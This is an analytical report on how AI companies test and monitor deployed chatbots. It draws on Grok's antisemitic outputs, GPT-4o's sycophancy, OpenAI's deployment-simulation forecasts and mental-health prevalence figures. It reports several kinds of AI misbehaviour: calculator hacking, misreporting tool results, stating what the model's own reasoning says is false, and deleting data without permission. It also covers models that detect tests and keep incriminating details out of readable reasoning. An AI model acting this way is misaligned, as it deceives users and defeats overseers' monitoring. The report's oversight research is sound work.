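On Wednesday 14 May, at about 3.15 am Pacific time, someone changed Grok's prompt again. For several hours, Grok answered questions about other subjects and then brought up "white genocide". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to check a baseball player's salary. The replies were public and absurd, so X users noticed quickly. The fault ended the same day and many of the replies were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

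Late on Thursday, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed its review process. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers. Platformer welcomed the plan, "assuming xAI actually follows through".

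The May edit never went through the tests, so a better set of test questions would not have helped. The simplest safeguard would have been to monitor the prompt. A program that compared the live prompt with the last approved one every minute could have raised an alarm before most Americans woke up, without checking any posts.

### Grok in July: instructions from old code

On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". That weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI edited its now-public prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeatedly attacked people with Jewish surnames. A group of US lawmakers wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. They also asked what had become of the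 checks promised in May (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

xAI mainly blamed something other than the published prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its explanation that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot added a set of outdated instructions. By removing parts of these and comparing the results, engineers traced the fault to a few lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Grok reads the thread before it replies, so when the thread contained hate, these instructions led it to write more. A standalone chatbot has much less exposure to this, because strangers do not normally post in the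 user's conversation.

The model had not changed. In a letter to lawmakers, which Jewish Insider obtained, xAI's head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said it was in the code connecting Grok to X. xAI says it normally tests a new model alone and then again as part of @Grok, with the system prompt and tools in place. The company did not say whether the July code update went through those tests.

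Some evidence suggests that the problem started earlier. *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (Axios, 2025) notes that Grok had already written on 5 July that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council said that Grok had used an antisemitic catchphrase hundreds of times and that this was not new. He blamed prompts from a few days before. The bad code could have made an existing tendency much worse. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because they could read the published prompt but not the added instructions.

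Sources also differ on when it ended. xAI says it turned @Grok off at about 3.13 pm on 8 July, after 16 hours. Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* puts the last public reply at 5.43 pm, nearly 19 hours after the update. Before its public replies stopped, Grok answered with pictures instead of text for a while. The private version stayed available throughout.

xAI says its staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. That evening, Grok's account wrote that xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited "the millions of users on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). A fault that begins at 11 pm is exactly what a round-the-clock team is for. In xAI's defence, the worst posts depended on hateful threads, and there may have been few of them overnight. The delay on Tuesday is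 harder to excuse. Even if "morning" meant a minute before noon, more than three hours passed before xAI turned Grok off.

Counting how often Grok repeated phrases could have helped. A filter for hateful words might have missed the catchphrase "every damn time" because it contains no slur. A program can detect unusual repetition without interpreting the phrase, and 100 uses in an hour would probably have stood out even if Grok had used it before.

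### Edits too small to count as releases

Most prompt edits cause no scandal, but they can still change a product considerably. According to The Decoder, The New York Times tested Grok under successive prompts and found that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the political right on more than half the questions. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. xAI did not have to retrain the model, and a user who asked a question or two would hardly have noticed the change.

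Similar changes can happen under an unchanged product name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which researchers accessed ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Test results can also differ when the product hasn't changed. In another study the paper cites, models gave a different answer 2.8 or 7 percent of the time when researchers asked the same version again. Testers need to measure this baseline before they attribute a difference to a change in the product.

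Companies tell outsiders little about such updates. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Meta, on their public documents. Of the seven that offer both a chatbot and developer access, none discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to log and disclose, within a set period, any change to a system prompt, filter, search tool or similar component. Only a large measured change in what the model can do or refuses to do would require a full new assessment. This division seems sensible, since xAI and OpenAI could hardly repeat months of testing each time they add a sentence to a prompt.

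Disclosure alone would have helped little with Grok in July. xAI already published its prompts, and journalists were discussing the new one by 8 July. But the harmful instructions came from code that xAI had not published and said it had not meant to activate.

A short automatic test after every change would have been more useful. If a fault affects 5 percent of replies, 100 varied questions have a 99 percent chance of producing it at least once. Such a test would very likely have caught the May edit if xAI had also run it every hour, so that nobody could skip the test. Catching the July fault would have required sample threads containing extremist posts. xAI simulated the offending threads afterwards to confirm its fix, so it could have run a similar test before the update.

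### What the companies fixed

OpenAI promised to treat personality problems, deception and similar issues as reasons to block a launch, even when trial results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to announce small updates and let some volunteers try new versions early. It later began testing new models on replayed conversations. The GPT-5 System Card, published in August, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better, of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early trials on live traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent less prevalent for free users and 75 percent less prevalent for paying users.

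OpenAI did not publish the prevalence itself, so the fall could be from 10 percent of answers to 3 percent or from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader judged the finished model, some of the gain may come from the model learning to produce what that grader scores highly. That would repeat, in a milder form, the mistake of training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

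OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year.

xAI's fixes in May were mostly about who could edit the prompt. In July it deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding code and said it had added tests before release and new monitoring tools. It has published no measurements comparable to OpenAI's. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that the company's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, so the round-the-clock team,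 if it existed, must have drawn on other staff. In March 2026, X was again investigating Grok over racist posts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). That was two months after the surge in sexualised images.

### Who caught the faults

| Fault | What the company changed | Time live | Who raised the alarm in public | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
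| ChatGPT, April | The model, through training | About 5 days | Users | New system prompt, then the March version |
| Grok, May | The system prompt | Several hours | Users | Previous prompt |
| Grok, July | Code that added old instructions | 16 to 19 hours | Users, then the Anti-Defamation League | No more public replies |

These cases can be read as successes for monitoring. Each acute fault ended within about five days, which no yearly review could have achieved. OpenAI's staff watched the update from the start, had the authority to withdraw it, and did so over a weekend. User feedback was one of their signals, and listening to complaints is a form of monitoring.

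However, the public seems to have done most of the detecting. OpenAI doesn't say which of its internal signals looked bad. Thumbs ratings and daily returns had favoured HH in the trial, so a dashboard built from them would probably still have shown a successful launch on Saturday. After the release, people could explain in words, and in public, what they disliked. xAI had promised a team to respond to incidents, but two months later its account thanked users for finding one.

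Complaints are also a biased signal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT's flattery, found that only about 10 percent expressed positive feelings about it, although most people in the experiment with three assistants chose the flattering one. Complaints and approval ratings can thus conflict, and neither measures how often the model flatters people. To measure that, a company has to grade a random sample of answers, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

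Users also notice some faults more easily than others. They caught a chatbot that praised the idea of a soggy cereal café and one that answered a baseball question with South African politics. They were much less effective at catching GG's milder flattery, and measuring Grok's political shift took a systematic test by a newspaper. Faults are easier to notice in public replies, because strangers can see the same odd answer under many posts. In private messages, each person might see it once and assume it was an isolated mistake.

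Testing before release would have been a better remedy than monitoring for OpenAI's April update and xAI's July update. A sycophancy test was available, OpenAI's own experts had doubts, and xAI could have simulated hostile threads. xAI's May edit bypassed testing altogether, so only a check on the live system could have caught it, and xAI would also have needed someone awake to respond.

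## Testing the next model on past conversations: OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's checks on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o missed the model's flattery partly because the release process had no test for it. In June 2026 the company published a method that relies less on guessing what might go wrong. The method, called *deployment simulation*, takes real conversations that people had with the current model and has the next model write the replies. It makes the strongest case so far that better testing before release would catch most harms. The evidence comes from ChatGPT, a standalone chatbot with private conversations, so parts of it apply to social platforms only with changes.

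### Five steps

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a five-step procedure. Suppose some friends are planning a dinner with ChatGPT's help, and after ten messages one of them asks how to split a bill of $217 seven ways. First, OpenAI draws this message at random from its recent traffic, after software has removed names and account details. It keeps the conversation up to that point and deletes the old model's answer and everything after it. Second, the unreleased model answers the same message, with tools such as web search available. Third, an automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before. It might notice that the new model opened its web browser to do the division and then behaved as though it had looked something up.

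OpenAI would add this fault to its list. In the fourth step, it would forecast the rate of each listed fault from the share of new answers that graders flag for it. In the fifth step, after the release, the same graders would label live traffic under the same instructions to check the forecast.

The example describes a real fault, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking* and which appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. When the researchers later simulated that release, their auditor found the fault. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common fault, and the researchers already knew about it.

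The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The graders looked for 20 categories of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model hasn't done.

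The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. The GPT-5.4 test was closer to a real trial, because they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts on 20 April. The model had been public for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at its live results until 21 April. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures they compared the forecasts with, and both corrections made their method look worse.

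### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The two methods share nine categories of harmful content, giving 27 comparisons across the three new releases. In 13 of these, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. Neither method predicted the rise in sexual content from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1.

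Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. None of the four models had failed any extremism prompt, so that test predicted no change, while the live rate rose, fell and rose again. This is a real weakness, because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank them. In the other ten cases the results were closer, with nine correct predictions from the simulation and seven from the difficult prompts. For the 14 smaller changes, the difficult prompts did slightly better, with nine correct predictions to the simulation's eight.

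Tests on difficult prompts also don't measure how common a fault is in live use. GPT-5.1 failed about 16 percent of the difficult prompts on hate, but 38 in 100,000 of its live replies contained hateful content. The simulation directly estimates the rate in live replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be estimated at about 15 or 7.

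Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases). A high correlation is easier to reach here because some faults are common in every model and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecasts and the live rates, compared with 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

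Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a forecast that nothing would change, and the simulation did no better overall. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, about what would be expected by chance, and its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the faults, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
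| Misreporting or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning says is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the live result. If the forecast rate is *p* and the live rate is *q*, the score per reply is −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)], and lower is better. Common faults affect the score most, so three categories decided the outcome. Measured in ten-thousandths, the simulation scored 9.7 better than the old rates on misreported tools, but 10.0 worse on false statements and 5.7 worse on calculator hacking. The other 17 categories together made a difference of about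 0.5.

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction. A safety team relying on it would have thought the fault was almost gone when it was about to triple. False statements were also forecast to fall, by about half, but they rose by a fifth.

The researchers defend the method by pointing out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made a forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation came closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the nine where it changed less. The researchers consider large changes the most important to predict, and a company deciding whether to release a model would surely agree. But the company learns which categories changed most only after the release, so when it decides, it can't tell which of its 20 forecasts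 is off by a factor of 21.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people's conversations have changed since OpenAI collected the sample. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own release. This removed any difference in the conversations, so any remaining gap between simulated and live rates had to come from the simulated product. They then measured the effect of the older sample by comparing these answers with the ones GPT-5.4 had given in GPT-5.2's conversations.

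Differences between the simulated product and ChatGPT caused most of the largest errors. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was their software for running the model, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since changed. OpenAI finds this encouraging because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will type.

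Reproducing the product accurately can also be difficult. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler because code around the model added old instructions. A simulation that left out this code would have had Grok answer the same threads without those instructions. On X, the simulation would also need each thread and the search results as they were when the user wrote.

OpenAI has tried to solve a similar problem for Codex, its coding agent, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent, so a second model imitates the tools' responses. It has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a store of past tool responses, and read-only connections to outside services. Another model was then given pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. It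 chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation used none of these aids and 49.5 percent when it used all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

OpenAI was already using the method in releases by April. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model after GPT-5.4, estimated that about 56 in 100,000 replies might break the harassment rules. It called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged "significant biases" in some estimates. The estimate also excludes the effect of ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected fewer violations in the live product.

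Williams and colleagues tracked the rates week by week and found that the rates in a typical category varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. The largest changes still tended to come with new models. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments during a release may explain some of the weekly variation. Even a forecast from a perfect simulation can therefore be right in the first two weeks and wrong two months later, even if the model hasn't been replaced.

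### The arithmetic of rare harm

A simulation may also find nothing because a fault is rare. After *n* replies without a case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The limit of 3 in 10,000 for a perfect score on 10,000 test requests is one example. The 3 appears because, for a small failure rate *p*, the chance of seeing no case is close to *e* to the power of −*np*, which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3.

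With 100,000 clean samples, the limit is 3 per 100,000. On a service that sends 100 million replies a day, that would allow up to 3,000 harmful replies daily from a fault the test never showed. With a million clean samples, the limit falls to 300 a day. To lower it to ten, the company would have to generate and grade 30 million replies.

In practice the limits are looser, because an auditor may not recognise a new kind of fault from one example. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 live conversations with GPT-5.4 for new types of misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend, and found none. The rule of three would put the limit at about 0.4 per 100,000. But they assumed only that their audit would notice a fault that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten different new faults at once. Under those assumptions, the search could rule out only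 rates above 2.9 per 100,000, seven times the rule-of-three limit. OpenAI says that in these experiments the simulation could not measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would occur 500 times a day on the same imaginary service.

The researchers say they could miss, for example, a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million would have slightly less than a 10 percent chance of containing it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate, and they want red-teaming to continue for the worst cases. Red-teamers can find rare faults because they search for them deliberately, but they have to think of them first.

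The same arithmetic applies to monitoring, but the sample keeps growing. A company that grades 100,000 live replies a day has three million after a month. If it has still seen no case, the limit is 100 cases a day, provided the rate has been steady and the grader makes few mistakes. The company can also run a filter that takes little compute over every reply, and users will report some cases that the sample missed, though only after someone has been harmed.

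### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary tests have a further weakness with language models, because a model may detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it detects a test, the results will look too good. The results can also look too bad, since a model may take less care when it treats the scenario as unreal. In both cases, the company learns less than it thinks about how the model behaves with users.

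Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It correctly labelled 99 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or an order to produce a file called "solution.py". It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. Many of the mislabelled real conversations came from people trying the model out or doing homework.

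A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment. Such statements appeared in 26.8 percent of cases in a set of tests for scheming, such as sabotaging work or hiding aims, compared with 0.018 percent in live traffic and 0.007 percent in the simulation. For most companies, the low rate in the simulation may be a better reason to adopt the method than its forecasts of exact rates.

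This advantage may be shrinking, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is reassuring if models that suspect a test say so in their reasoning.

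According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. The graders for dishonesty in the simulation study read a model's reasoning as well as its answer, and without the reasoning they may not be able to tell a lie from a mistake. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, one of the study's lead researchers, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend because the company's strategy has no good substitute for readable reasoning. If a model hides its intentions in a simulation, the forecast rate of dishonesty could be too low. The same graders would then find an equally low rate after release, which would make the forecast look accurate.

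### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT's models and agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed. The researchers had recent models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of faults with those in live traffic.

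The old WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect. In the main study, which ran the same test on three models, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly showed which of two models had a given fault less often 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also led GPT-5.1 to show calculator hacking at about the rate seen in live use, although none of the original conversations could have contained it. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the graders raised the average error on dishonesty and similar faults only from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

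WildChat did much worse on faults that arise when a model uses tools or carries out longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found raw errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with such work than for the rest. WildChat's conversations are mostly short. Two thirds of those they used had no more than two messages from the user, and in 3 percent the user wrote only a greeting.

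Because anyone can download WildChat, it also allows comparisons between companies. The researchers replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. The agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. It may mean that ordinary chats reveal serious risks, or that both tests mostly detect everyday faults. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, although a second OpenAI judge gave nearly the same order.

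Outsiders could build a more recent collection than WildChat from Grok's public replies. Fontana and colleagues gathered two million conversations with @Grok in about five weeks, including the posts it was answering. A researcher with developer access to the next Grok model could have it answer the same posts. This would test only the model, unless xAI also supplied the filters, search tools and system prompt that Grok uses on X. The test would not cover private chats.

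### What past conversations leave out

A sample of old conversations shows only what people asked of the old product. X had no record of people using the "Edit Image" button before it appeared. Users had been asking Grok to undress women since at least May 2025, so replaying older requests with the new image model might well have shown that it complied, which would have been reason enough to stop. But the replay could not have shown how many more people would soon ask. If such requests made up one in a thousand of the old sample and one in four after the launch, even a perfect simulation would have underestimated their frequency by a factor of 250. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a large change in what a model can do. Their evidence comes from four closely related models that people used in much the same way.

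The study also deliberately covered only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business customers, developers and Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps conversations out of a user's history. Some people presumably choose these settings for their most sensitive subjects, so the sample may understate the faults in those conversations. A similar study of Meta's apps would miss chats in incognito mode. For technical reasons, the researchers also dropped every conversation with a file attached, which probably removed most requests to edit a photo.

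Each simulation ends after one new reply, so the new model always continues a conversation shaped by the old model's replies, good or bad. A model that agrees slightly too readily might do no harm in any single reply but still lead a user into a false belief over 50 messages. Users' reactions also matter, because people press harder or give up depending on the replies they get. The researchers simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But their graders labelled only the last reply, so slow changes over a conversation would have been hard to see.

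The simulation's largest omission for a social platform is what happens after the model replies. It gives equal weight to a reply read by one person and a reply that a feed shows to two million. It cannot show that other users will copy a successful request, as X users did with Grok's edits, or that a thousand accounts will post nearly the same text. A platform could weight each simulated reply by the original reply's audience. That would improve the estimate for ordinary replies, but a new kind of reply may spread very differently from the one it replaces.

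A company that uses the method also has to keep monitoring after the release. The method needs recent conversations, and the weekly variation suggests that they should be as recent as possible. WildChat gives an idea of what happens when no new conversations come in. The fifth step is monitoring too, and without it OpenAI would have no reason to doubt its forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking. Unlike a conventional test, the method runs on real people's private messages, so a company that adopts it has to protect users' conversations before the release as well as after it.

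## Measuring harm in private conversations: OpenAI's mental-health figures and Anthropic's Clio

Public complaints exposed the faults in Grok and GPT-4o. But a person developing a delusion is unlikely to complain that the chatbot agrees with them, and nobody else sees the replies in a private conversation. When puzzling emails from users reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, the company couldn't tell how common the problem was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

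A company can search private conversations for harm in two ways. It can define a harm in advance and have a grader count cases of it, as OpenAI did for mental-health crises in October 2025. Or it can use software to group conversations, then look through the groups for problems nobody has defined yet, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio. Both examples come from standalone chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, but a social media company could do the same with its own assistant's conversations, unless encryption stops it from reading them.

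### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 1 billion | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.05% |
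| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.03% |

The numbers in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* are based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The billion-user column assumes that the percentages have stayed the same, which may be wrong. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Out of 800 million users, between 1.2 million and about 3 million show at least one sign.

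The percentages also depend on whether they count users or messages, and over what period. A user in crisis may send dozens of ordinary messages in the same week, so the share of messages is lower than the share of users. The two suicide figures also cover different signs. The figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Over a year, the share of users would be 0.15 percent if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, but nearly 8 percent if they were different people each week.

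To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each problem and what makes a reply good or bad. Outside experts reviewed its definitions, and OpenAI then measured live traffic. It doesn't give the number of conversations it examined, the grader's error rates or a margin of error. It calls the figures an initial analysis that "may change materially".

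More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the wider project, mostly by writing ideal replies, rating ChatGPT's replies and giving advice. OpenAI doesn't mention any clinician checking a sample of the labels behind the prevalence estimates. Psychiatrists and psychologists did compare more than 1,800 replies, and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of judgements. Two people guessing at random between two options would agree half the time, so the experts shared a standard, but a loose one. These figures cover ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and agreement on whether a user's messages show signs of psychosis could be higher or lower.

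OpenAI also estimates that, in live traffic, the update reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 percent in conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and by about 80 percent where users seemed too attached to ChatGPT. As with its sycophancy results, it does not give the starting rate. The public therefore has a rough idea of how many people in crisis write to ChatGPT each week, but not of how many get a bad answer, which would be more useful for judging the product.

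According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its tests for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis, mania or delusions did not exist when it released the August version of GPT-5's chat model. When OpenAI later ran them on that version, 51 percent of the replies about reliance and 27 percent of those about mental illness were acceptable, compared with 98 and 93 percent for the October version. OpenAI had deliberately built the tests from cases that its models handled badly, so the August version was almost certain to score low. Even so, the tests would have been useful in August, and OpenAI has since used what it learned from live use to improve its standard pre-release checks, which now cover both subjects.

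A grader that reads one conversation at a time will also miss some people whose warning signs only become clear over several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A model writes short notes on earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when a later request may be risky. In difficult suicide and self-harm test cases that spanned several conversations, safe replies became 39 percent more common. OpenAI did not publish new prevalence figures with this update, and those from October 2025 appear to be its latest.

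### When most flags are wrong

OpenAI warns in a footnote that even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its own figures also concern rare events. Suppose 0.15 percent of 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, show signs of suicidal planning, and a grader catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The grader would correctly flag about 1.1 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million.

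The grader then finds 1.08 million of the people at risk and misses 120,000. It also wrongly flags about 8 million others, such as novelists, nurses and people quoting song lyrics. Altogether it flags 9.1 million people, or 1.13 percent of users, and only about 12 percent of those flagged are at risk.

Whether such a grader is accurate enough depends on what the company does when a conversation is flagged. Showing a helpline number to 8 million people who don't need it does little harm. Reviewing every flagged case by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 19,000 full-time staff. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI's actual team as "tiny" and unable to keep up with the disturbing messages. If the company called the police about everyone flagged, it would be wrong in 88 cases out of 100.

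A second grader that checks only the flagged users can remove many of the false flags. If it has the same error rates as the first, it keeps 972,000 real cases and about 80,000 false ones, so 92 percent of the final flags are correct. But the two graders together miss 19 percent of the people at risk. The calculation also assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. Two language models may well both mistake the same novelist for a suicidal person, in which case the second check removes far fewer errors.

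Grading individual messages creates another problem when the company reports the share of users with at least one flagged message. If the grader wrongly flags one message in 10,000, someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 1 percent chance of at least one false flag that week, and someone who sends 1,000 has a chance of almost 10 percent. Heavy users would appear more troubled than light users even if they weren't.

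### Recovering the true rate

A company that knows its grader's error rates can correct for them. The method comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. Call the true prevalence π, the share of real cases that the grader catches *s*, and the share of other cases that it wrongly flags *f*. The share it flags in total, *p*, is then

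*p* = *s*π + *f*(1 − π).

Solving this for the true prevalence gives

π = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, π is (0.01134 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.15 percent. The formula is exact, but the result depends heavily on *f*. In the table, the flagged share stays at 1.13 percent and only the assumed error rates change.

| Real cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Estimated true rate | People, out of 800 million |
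|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.17% | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.27% | 2.2 million |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.26% | 2.1 million |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.04% | 300,000 |
| 90% | 1.2% | below zero | impossible |

Wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of users changes the estimate about as much as missing half the real cases instead of almost none. OpenAI doesn't say whether its 0.15 percent is the raw share of users flagged or has been corrected for grading errors. If it is raw, and the grader caught 90 percent of cases but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users, the true number was about 450,000 people instead of 1.2 million. If the grader instead flagged no one wrongly but caught only half the cases, the number was 2.4 million.

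Measuring the error rates requires people to read and label conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when a grader is weak. If *s* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.2, the formula divides by 0.1, which makes any error in *p* ten times larger. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader that found only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in an AI agent's conversations with customers. In one part of the study it flagged nothing, so a dashboard built on it would have shown zero faults there.

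To measure a false-flag rate of 1 percent to within a tenth of a point, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 38,000 people who are not at risk, and even then the estimated share of users at risk could lie anywhere between 0.04 and 0.26 percent. Reviewing a random sample of the flagged users takes much less work. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 of them and confirmed 119, then about 12 percent of the 1.13 percent flagged would be at risk, or 0.135 percent of all users, with a margin of about 0.02 points either way. Reviewers would still need to add the cases the grader missed. In the example, these are only about one in every 6,600 unflagged users, so reviewers would look first at people the grader nearly flagged, and then adjust for that selection.

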